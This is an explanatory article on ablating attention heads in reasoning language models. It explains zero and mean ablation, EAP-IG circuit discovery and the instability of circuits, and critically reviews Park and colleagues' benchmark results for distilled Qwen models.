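# Effects of Ablating Attention Heads on Reasoning in Fine-Tuned Language Models

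## What is an attention head, and what does ablating one mean?

Attention-head ablation is an experiment in which researchers switch off one or more small components of a language model and measure how its behaviour changes. Attention heads are parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. They copy and transform information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Researchers first tried the experiment in 2019 on translation models and early language models, and more recently on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In the central study of this kind, *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) switched off groups of about 5 to 10 heads and re-ran the models on mathematics and science tests. Some removals reduced every score to zero, many changed the scores a little,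 and some raised the model's score.

The higher scores are surprising because training adjusts all of a model's components together to improve its output, so one would expect removing a head to lower scores or, at best, leave them unchanged. To judge whether the gains are real and what could cause them, we need to know exactly what ablation removes.

### Inside one layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus what each layer so far has added.

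A layer adds to the stream in two steps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, set them out in a form that comes to this, with $h$ for the stream as it enters the layer and $a_i$ for the output of head $i$:

$$h_{mid} = h + \sum_i a_i(h)$$

$$h_{next} = h_{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(h_{mid})$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that processes each token position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. The layer's result is the sum of $h$, the head outputs, and the MLP output. Because the MLP takes $h_{mid}$ as its input, removing a head changes this result both directly and through the MLP. Real models also rescale the vector before each step, which Zheng and colleagues leave out of their equations, so a missing head can slightly change the relative size of everything else in the stream.

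To compute its output for one token, a head first multiplies that token's vector by a matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors of that token and all earlier tokens by a second matrix to get keys, and by a third to get values $v_j$. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $A_j$ that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, $r = \sum_j A_j v_j$, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ to get the vector that it adds to the stream, $a = W_O r$. In a mathematics problem, for example, a head might put most of its weight on the place where the text first states what $x$ equals, and copy that information to the current token.

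Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and summing the results. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and a researcher can delete one head's term from the sum without changing the others in that layer.

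Most current models use a variant called grouped-query attention, according to *HydraHead* (2026). To produce each new token, the hardware has to reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which is slow. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) reduced the load by sorting the query heads into groups that each share one set of keys and values. A layer with 12 query heads in 2 groups computes 12 sets of queries but only 2 sets of keys and values. On T5-XXL, an older Google model, using 8 groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Each query head keeps its own attention weights, and *TransMLA* (2025) writes the layer's output as a sum with one term per query head. Ablating a head in such a model means removing one query head's term, while the shared keys and values stay in place for the rest of the group.

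### Three ways to intervene

Let $a_{i,t}(x)$ be the vector that head $i$ adds to the residual stream at token position $t$ when the input is $x$, and let $S$ be the set of heads under test. For the heads in $S$ only, each intervention replaces $a_{i,t}(x)$ with another vector.

Zero ablation replaces it with zeros at every position:

$$\tilde a_{i,t}(x) = 0$$

Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of inputs:

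$$\tilde a_{i,t}(x) = \mu_{i,t}, \quad \mu_{i,t} = \text{average of } a_{i,t}(x') \text{ over reference inputs } x'$$

Activation scaling multiplies it by a constant:

$$\tilde a_{i,t}(x) = c \cdot a_{i,t}(x)$$

Scaling by $c = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, and scaling by $c = 0$ is the same as zero ablation. Park and colleagues used $c = 0.5$ to weaken heads and $c = 1.3$ to strengthen them.

They also split a head's output into two parts, $a = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is the head's mean output and $\delta$ is the deviation from that mean on the current input. Suppose a head adds only two numbers to the stream, and on three reference prompts it adds (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Its mean is (2, 2), so its output on the first prompt is the mean plus a deviation of (1, −1).

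| Operation on the first prompt | Left of the mean | Left of the deviation | The head adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Scaling by 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Scaling by 1.3 | (2.6, 2.6) | (1.3, −1.3) | (3.9, 1.3) |

Only the deviation depends on the question. The mean is constant, but the later layers were trained with it present and may rely on it. If a head adds (2, 2) for every prompt, its output carries no information about the question. Mean ablation of that head changes nothing, but zero ablation could still do serious damage. The two methods can therefore give different rankings of the same heads, and researchers disagree about which suits long reasoning texts. Park and colleagues chose zero ablation for their main experiments.

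Ablating a head affects later layers too, because every later head and MLP receives a modified residual stream. The model also produces its answer one token at a time and takes each token back as input, so an early change in wording can alter the rest of a long solution.

### The experiments of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the heads of a trained English-to-French translation model one at a time. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human reference translations. The encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence, has 96 heads in 6 layers of 16. For 88 of these heads, removing any one made no statistically significant difference to the score at the 1% level. Among the other eight, removing any one of four lowered the score by at most 0.53 points, and removing any one of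 the remaining four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24 points.

Gains from ablation have been reported since the method was first used. With 96 tests at a 1% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive, fewer than the four significant gains found. Those gains are tiny, though, each under 1% of the score.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that such gains can be partly luck, because picking the best of 16 heads on a test favors heads that happen to do well on that test. For each of the model's 18 attention layers, Michel and colleagues made a reduced model by removing every head in that layer but the best one. When they chose that head and scored the model on the same test sentences, 9 of the 18 reduced models beat the intact one, by up to 0.24 BLEU. When they chose the head on those sentences but scored the model on the next year's set, only 3 of the 18 did, by at most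 0.09 BLEU.

Most layers still worked adequately when reduced to one head, but the same reduction in the last layer connecting the decoder to the encoder lowered BLEU by 13.56 points on the first set and 18.89 on the second. Michel and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model with 144 heads, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Cutting any single BERT layer to one head made no significant difference.

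They then removed heads across each whole model, starting with those whose removal was estimated, from gradients, to affect the loss (the training measure of error) least. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable drop in performance, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. The effects of removing individual heads were also somewhat consistent across different kinds of text, with a correlation above 0.5 between two test sets.

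Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reached a similar result with a different method. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate, then continued training an already trained translation model with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. This training closed the gates of the heads whose removal did the least harm. On English-to-Russian news text, the model lost 0.15 BLEU with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, it lost 0.25 BLEU with 44 removed.

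When Voita and colleagues put gates on the decoder's heads as well, one version with 75 of the original 144 heads scored 29.62, effectively the same as the full model's 29.6. Nearly half the heads were therefore dispensable after some retraining. This differs from a plain ablation because the retraining gave the remaining encoder heads time to adapt. As the pruning went on, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too.

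### What an ablation can and cannot show

The result of an ablation is a difference between two scores. If $M(f)$ is the intact model's score on some test and $M(f_S)$ its score with the heads in $S$ ablated, the drop is

$$\Delta(S) = M(f) - M(f_S)$$

$\Delta$ is positive when ablation lowers performance and negative when it raises it. A large drop, if it is greater than chance would explain, shows that the intact model depended on those heads for that test under that intervention. Park and colleagues interpret their own zero ablations this narrowly. They treat a large drop after completely removing a group of heads only as evidence that the group is necessary, and leave finer questions of mechanism to other methods.

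A small drop is harder to interpret, mainly because heads can duplicate one another and later components can compensate for a loss (reviewed in Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). If two heads copy the same number forward, removing only one changes nothing, so tests on single heads would make both look useless even though removing both ruins the answer.

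Nor does a score difference tell anyone what a head computes. A head that carries a digit from one line of a calculation to the next and a head that supplies a constant which later layers need could produce the same drop. To find out what their heads did, Voita and colleagues had to look at the attention weights. They classed a head as positional, for instance, if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and they compared other heads with the output of a grammar parser. Pruning then showed that heads with such roles were the last to go. (Kadem and Zheng report that the positional heads were among the least important. The 2019 paper has them among the most important.)

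The same limit applies when a score rises. A real gain means the head's output, combined with the rest of that model, was making correct answers less likely on the questions tested, though the head may still be useful on others.

### How models learn to reason

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is the training that follows, and the studies of reasoning heads involve three kinds.

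Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate written example answers. For a question $x$ with example answer $y$, training minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which raises the probability of each token of $y$ given the question and the tokens before it. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps to follow its heads over time.

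Distillation here means the same kind of fine-tuning, but on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. A smaller model, the student, is trained to reproduce them. Park and colleagues used two existing students, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, of the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both began as Qwen2.5-Math models, so their heads can be compared before and after distillation.

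Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, so the model learns from rewards for its own attempts and needs no example solutions. For each question it produces a group of $G$ answers, and answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, for instance 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

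GRPO makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Park and colleagues used groups of 16 answers. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer to a hard question therefore gets a larger advantage than a correct answer to an easy one, and the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. In Park and colleagues' main runs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times smaller for GRPO than for SFT. Any comparison of how much the two methods change a model's heads has to account for this difference.

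### Tests and scores

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. On hard problems, the chain can run to thousands of tokens. The test score depends only on the final answer. The models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one question, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

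$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 0.5 and pass@4 is 1. An intervention can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k if it makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but less likely to find an unusual solution.

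The AIME and the AMC are American school mathematics competitions, and the AIME is harder. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25% on average. MATH-500 is a sample of competition problems. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that Park and colleagues used for training and other researchers use as a test. The tests differ greatly in size. The scores in the main ablation tables of *Thinking Sparks!* match whole numbers of correct answers out of 30 for each year's AIME, 83 for the AMC and 198 for GPQA, which is the size of its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.

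| Test | Questions | One question is worth |
|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 and AIME'25 | 30 each | 3.3 points |
| AMC | 83 | 1.2 points |
| GPQA (Diamond) | 198 | 0.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points |
| GSM8K (test portion) | 1,319 | 0.08 points |

A gain of 10 points on one year's AIME is three more correct answers.

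## How do researchers choose which heads to remove?

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smaller of Park and colleagues' two distilled models, has 336 attention heads. These form about 35 billion possible groups of five, which is too many groups to ablate each and compare the test scores. Researchers therefore rank the heads, or the connections between them, using a measure that takes less compute, and ablate only high-ranking heads. The conclusions they can draw about "reasoning heads" depend on what that measure detects.

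Park and colleagues choose heads with circuit analysis, which treats the model as a network. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node, because all the nodes share the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this network that reproduces the model's behaviour on a given task.

The direct way to test an edge is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one input, replaces what the edge carries with what it carried on a second input, and measures how much the output changes. Each edge needs its own run, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges even though it has only 144 heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge without a separate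 run for each one. Park and colleagues used EAP-IG for their main results.

### Scoring the edges

EAP-IG starts from pairs of inputs. In a test of subject-verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb such as "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The two inputs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so any difference inside the model comes from that change.

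The researcher runs the model on both inputs and records what each node adds to the residual stream. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean input and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. The activation difference is $\Delta z_u = z_u - z'_u$. If $u$ has the same output on both inputs, the difference is zero and so is the edge's score.

Park and colleagues then ask how much the difference matters to the model's output. They measure the output with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $L$, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities match those on the clean input and grows as they move apart. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with the input to $v$.

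An older method, plain edge attribution patching (EAP), takes this gradient only at the clean input. That can badly mislead, because the output may have levelled off there even though a large change to the edge would alter it. With KL divergence the problem is total: $L$ is at its minimum on the clean input, so the gradient is always zero. EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two inputs, moving in equal steps from the corrupted one to the clean one. With $x$ and $x'$ for the clean and corrupted inputs, written as the vectors that represent their tokens, the score is

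$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \Delta z_u \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Suppose an edge carries only two numbers, (3, 1) on the clean input and (1, 2) on the corrupted one. Then $\Delta z_u$ = (2, −1). With $m = 4$, the gradients might be:

| Share of the clean input in the blend | Gradient at $v$ |
|---|---|
| 25% | (−0.8, 0.4) |
| 50% | (−0.6, 0.2) |
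| 75% | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| 100% | (0, 0) |
| Average | (−0.4, 0.2) |

The score is 2 × (−0.4) + (−1) × 0.2 = −1.0, so switching this edge from its corrupted to its clean value should bring the output about 1.0 closer to the clean output. Plain EAP would use only the 100% row and give the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues found five steps enough. (Park and colleagues' appendix gives a typical range of 5 to 8 in one place and a setting of 100 in another.)

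The researcher then averages the absolute scores over many prompts, ranks the edges and keeps the top $n$. A pruning step deletes any node left without an incoming or an outgoing edge. Hanna and colleagues point out that keeping only edges with a helpful sign would discard components that are important because they lower performance. A circuit can therefore contain heads that make the right answer less likely, and removing one of them can improve performance. KL divergence is even less tied to correctness, since it measures only the distance from the clean output, whether or not that output leads to a correct answer.

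Last comes a check on faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit alone behaves like the whole model. The researcher gives the model the clean input but feeds corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit. If $M$ and $M'$ are the whole model's results on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $M_C$ is the circuit's result, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_C - M'}{M - M'}$$

If the whole model scores 0.8 on the clean input and −0.6 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 0.66 has a faithfulness of 1.26 / 1.4, or 0.9. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that kept 1 to 2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. On six simple language tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of plain EAP. Park and colleagues describe this check as part of their method but report no faithfulness scores, so readers cannot tell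 how much of the reasoning models' behaviour their circuits reproduce.

### From two circuits to a list of heads

To find heads that post-training brought into use, Park and colleagues use the same benchmark to build one circuit for the base model and one for the post-trained model, then compare the circuits' heads. They keep the top 5,000 edges and simplify the circuit with a threshold of 0.1. The edge in the example above, with its score of 1.0, would remain. An edge with the same gradients but an activation difference of only (0.1, 0) would score 0.04 and be removed.

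If $H_{base}$ and $H_{post}$ are the sets of heads in the two circuits, then

$$\text{emergent heads} = H_{post} \setminus H_{base}, \qquad \text{base-model heads} = H_{base} \setminus H_{post}$$

Emergent heads, which Park and colleagues also call reasoning heads, appear only in the circuit after post-training. Base-model heads appear only in the circuit before it. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its descendants, with AIME'24 problems as input, the counts were:

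| Model | Heads counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (baseline) | in its circuit | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | emergent | 32 |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k | emergent | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | emergent | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | emergent | 20 |

About two-thirds of the baseline's circuit heads remain in the circuit after distillation. By these figures, the distilled circuit has about 69 heads, roughly a fifth of the model, and about 19 heads count as base-model heads. All 336 heads exist both before and after training, and a head is called "emergent" only because its edges passed the cut in one circuit and failed it in the other.

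The paper lists five heads for each row of the table but gives no rule for choosing the 5 to 10 that each ablation removes. For comparison, Park and colleagues also removed base-model heads and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. For Qwen3-8B, whose written reasoning users can switch on or off, they compared the circuits for the two modes and selected the heads that appeared only in the circuit with reasoning off.

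### Reasoning or writing style?

The prompts are the weakest part of this procedure. For the post-trained model, the clean prompt contains the start of that model's typical answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt contains the start of an answer from the base model, such as "We'll use Python to help us". For the base model, researchers swap the two openings.

Unlike the subject-verb inputs, which differ in one word, these texts differ in tone, vocabulary and plan. A head that responds to chatty phrasing could show as large an activation difference as a head that carries a number between steps of a calculation. The texts also don't line up word for word, so the difference at a given position often compares unrelated tokens. Scoring edges by KL divergence favors those that restore the next-token probabilities after the clean opening, and near the start of an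 answer those probabilities depend largely on style.

The swap also makes the two circuits harder to compare, because they differ in their prompts' roles as well as in their models. A simple control would be to build circuits for the base model with the prompts in both arrangements. Any difference in heads between those two circuits could not come from post-training. Park and colleagues do not report such a control.

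Changing only the wording of a prompt can greatly change the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts that all test subject-verb agreement but follow different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for two other tasks and in a second small model. If the circuit for one grammatical rule changes this much with the wording, a change from "We'll use Python" to "Okay, so I have this problem" could plausibly bring in new heads without any change in how the model reasons.

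Which heads researchers choose also depends on how they corrupt the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared replacing a token with a similar one and adding random noise to the token vectors, using a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a date with a later year. The two methods identified mostly different heads.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that circuits built from prompts need a precise setup. They ran a partial check on a Llama model and its distilled version using sparse feature circuits, a method that breaks the residual stream into more interpretable features. In both this check and their main analysis, attention in the first layer became more important after distillation. But the check scored each layer's attention as one block, so it could not confirm the results for individual heads. It also used the same kind of prompts with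 sampled answers, so an effect of style could appear in both analyses.

### Small changes become new heads

A threshold turns a continuous score into membership or non-membership. Suppose four heads each have one outgoing edge, and the models' total scores are equal:

| Head | Score before | Score after | Label with a cut at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.11 | emergent |
| B | 0.01 | 0.90 | emergent |
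| C | 0.11 | 0.90 | in both circuits |
| D | 0.11 | 0.09 | base-model |

Heads A and B get the same label, although A has barely changed. Head C has become eight times more important but does not count as emergent. Which heads pass the 0.1 cutoff also depends on the scale of the scores. If the post-trained model's outputs differ more between the two openings than the base model's do, many of its scores will rise together and more of its heads will pass.

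The same artefact could repeat across training methods, because every row of emergent heads comes from a comparison with the same baseline. A head that narrowly missed the cutoff for the baseline circuit could easily be labelled emergent after both SFT and GRPO. Two of the heads that Park and colleagues name, head 8 in layer 0 and head 1 in layer 5, are emergent after SFT and after both GRPO runs. They may be a real shared effect of training on mathematics. Comparing their scores before and after training would show whether they are, but the paper gives only their labels.

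Park and colleagues do supply a graded measure. They sum the absolute scores of a head's outgoing edges and divide by the total for all heads, which gives the head's share of importance, $I$. The change in a head's importance is then

$$E = \frac{I_{post} - I_{pre}}{I_{post} + I_{pre} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $E$ runs from −1 to 1. Applied to the raw scores above, it gives 0.10 for head A and 0.98 for head B, which is the distinction that the labels lose. However, Park and colleagues compute $E$ only from edges that have already passed the threshold. If head A's edge misses the cut on every prompt in the base model, its earlier importance counts as zero and its $E$ is almost exactly 1, the same as for head B. The graded results agree broadly with the labels, but they are not an independent test of the cut.

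### How much circuits vary

A different sample of prompts may give a different circuit, even when the prompts' style and the threshold stay the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on three simple language tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling with replacement, built a circuit from each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

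The average index was 0.56, which is the value for two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 edges. The overlap was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a bad sign for work on larger models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is at least 0.8 over at least 100 such resamples. Park and colleagues report no comparable figure for theirs.

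Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges one by one in GPT-2 small, without gradient approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With scores from plain EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two EAP-IG circuits built with different averaging and patching methods shared only three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index was low partly because the circuits differed in size. One had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

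Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less in these experiments, with an average index of 0.80, which seems to conflict with the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between groups of templates. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before building each circuit. Averaging over many phrasings can hide differences between them. It does less to limit the effect of phrasing in a study like Park and colleagues', where the clean prompts all have one style and the corrupted prompts all have another.

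None of these experiments used long reasoning texts, and they compared edges rather than heads. A list of heads may be more stable than a list of edges, because a head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. The figures are still a strong reason to expect some of the 32 or 34 emergent heads to change with a new sample of prompts, although they do not show that Park and colleagues' lists are unstable.

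A better way of scoring edges can make the resulting circuits more stable. EAP-IG weights the gradient at every step equally, even if the edge's activation hardly changes in some steps. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 4 over four steps, with all of the change in the last one, and the gradients are −1, −1, −1 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of −0.75 and scores the edge −3. But the output did not respond while the activation was changing, so a score of zero makes more sense. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which multiplies each gradient by the change in that step and gives zero here. In their tests, its circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, though different templates still led to different circuits.

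### What to score, and at what scale

To compute any importance score, researchers must also choose a target, the part of the output on which they measure the effect of removing a head. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows that the final answer to a mathematics problem is a poor target in models that write out their reasoning.

Mishra tested two distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, and two ordinary instruction-following models of the same sizes. Mishra mean-ablated each head in turn and scored it by how much the model's loss rose on a chosen set of tokens. With the chain of thought in context, all four models gave the final-answer tokens an average probability above 99.6%, because the reasoning usually already states the answer and the model only has to copy it. Removing most heads therefore hardly affected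 the loss on these tokens. In the distilled models, a single head accounted for at least 97% of all measured importance, and the order of the remaining heads was close to arbitrary.

To see whether this mattered in practice, Mishra removed the lowest-ranked heads, 40 from the distilled 1.5B model and 44 from the ordinary one, and tested both models on GSM8K. Ranking heads by answer tokens instead of chain-of-thought tokens lowered accuracy by 27.6 points in the distilled model (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 points in the ordinary one (26.4 to 38.6), over five repeats with different calibration samples. The 7B results are inconclusive. With only three repeats, the ordinary model had an estimated drop of 20.5 points and the distilled model an estimated gain of 1.1 points, and both confidence intervals included zero.

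Park and colleagues' circuits probably avoid this problem, since their example prompts contain the beginnings of answers, not the final results. But the beginning of an answer is still far from most of the calculation. Mishra's results favour scoring the whole chain of thought, where the model does the work that the benchmark depends on.

How researchers measure a change in the output can matter as much as the target. *Ghost Heads Across Training* compares two versions of activation patching, a greedy one and a distributional one that considers the model's whole range of possible outputs. They agree on most components of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented language model, but at certain heads greedy patching shows a large effect and distributional patching shows almost none. A researcher using only the greedy version would list these "ghost heads" for removal.

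Mishra's results for the distilled 1.5B model suggest that researchers would not do better by looking at units smaller than heads. The median effect of removing one MLP neuron was smaller than the effect of numerical rounding. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. In 45 of 50 groups, removing the whole group raised the loss, even though the separate effects of its neurons summed to a decrease. Heads are much larger than neurons, and Mishra considers them big enough to measure one at a time, but the neuron experiment does not show whether the scores of five separate heads predict the effect of removing all five.

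Mishra also tried to separate heads that matter specifically for reasoning from heads that matter for everything. Each head's "reasoning-specific" score was its importance on reasoning text minus its importance on matched text without reasoning. The method found no reliable distinction, because the ranking by this score differed from the ranking by general importance about as much as the score's rankings on two halves of the data differed from each other. Among neurons, removing the top 1% by the reasoning-specific score raised the loss by 0.42, against 0.70 for the top 1% by general importance, so the neurons ranked as reasoning-specific mattered less to reasoning than the generally important ones.

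This casts doubt on the name "reasoning heads", although it does not directly test emergent heads, which Park and colleagues define by comparing two models, not two kinds of text. A head can enter the circuit after training on mathematics and still serve many other purposes. Removing TriviaQA heads from the distilled 1.5B model cut every reasoning score to zero, which suggests that some heads are needed both for reasoning and for answering TriviaQA questions.

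### Other ways to rank heads

Some researchers choose heads by their attention weights instead of by circuit analysis. One rule selects heads that attend unusually strongly to a few key sentences in the chain of thought, such as a statement of the plan. Another measures retrieval behaviour by counting how often a head puts its greatest weight on the earlier token that the model is about to copy.

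In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use information decomposition to rank heads. They record the size of each head's output at every step, then estimate for each pair of heads how much information about the next step only the two together provide, and how much each already provides alone. Heads with a high joint score were most common in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing such heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing heads from the other end of the ranking lowered it less.

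Researchers can also patch activations between a run with a chain of thought and a run without one, then select the heads that account for the difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) applies this method to 32 arithmetic word problems. Patching in random activations recovered essentially none of the difference, so patching alone does not produce the effect.

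Few studies compare these rules on the same task, but *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does so in a model that processes images as well as text. Patching 32 heads chosen by a patching search redirected the model's answer as intended in 74.0% of cases, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for heads chosen by where they attend. For random heads, the figure was about 2% or less. Heads chosen by attention came fairly close even though the test itself used patching, which favors heads chosen by patching.

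## What happens to benchmark scores when these heads are removed?

Park and colleagues tested their lists of heads on the distilled 1.5B and 7B models and the two Qwen2.5-Math models they came from. In separate runs, they zero-ablated emergent heads, base-model heads and TriviaQA heads, removing about 5 to 10 at a time from the distilled models and about 5 from the others. In another experiment, they used heads that emerged during their own SFT and GRPO training, and scaled some instead of removing them.

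The models answered at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely but keeps some randomness. The distilled models had a 32,000-token context. All scores are pass@1. Park and colleagues write that they averaged over 4 to 64 answers per question, but most scores in the tables correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, as they would with one answer per question. None of the tables includes a random-head control, in which researchers remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, so readers cannot tell how much of the damage would come from any removal of that size.

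### The distilled models

| Model | Heads removed | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | base-model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
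| | base-model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Removing emergent heads from the 1.5B model lowers its scores on all four benchmarks. The model loses one correct answer on AIME'24, three on AIME'25, three on GPQA and six on the AMC. The AMC score falls by 7.2 points, about twice the fall on AIME'24. Park and colleagues write that the declines are smaller on GPQA and the AMC, where they found fewer emergent heads, but this is right only for GPQA.

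Base-model heads should matter less to this model than its emergent heads, because they have dropped out of its circuit. The AIME results fit this. Removing the base-model heads leaves AIME'24 at 30.0 and lowers AIME'25 to 23.3, so the model gets three more AIME questions right than it does without its emergent heads. On GPQA and the AMC, however, it gets 15 fewer questions right without the base-model heads than without the emergent ones. The published head lists come from AIME'24 problems and may only capture what those problems need. That could reconcile the circuits with the GPQA and AMC results, but the only evidence for it is the three-question difference on the AIME tests.

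Removing the TriviaQA heads leaves the 1.5B model unable to answer any of the 341 questions correctly. The zero on GPQA is the most informative result, because a model that could no longer reason but could still pick an option would get about 50 of the 198 questions right by chance. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers. The collapse is therefore little evidence about reasoning in particular, and the label "TriviaQA heads" describes how Park and colleagues found these heads better than what the heads do.

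Removing heads affects the 7B model quite differently. All three removals raise its AIME'24 score, from 12 correct answers to 16, 16 and 15. Most other scores change by a few points at most. The largest change outside AIME'24 is a rise from 43.3 to 50.0 on AIME'25 when the TriviaQA heads are removed. The largest fall is 3.6 points, on the AMC without the emergent heads. No score falls without the base-model heads.

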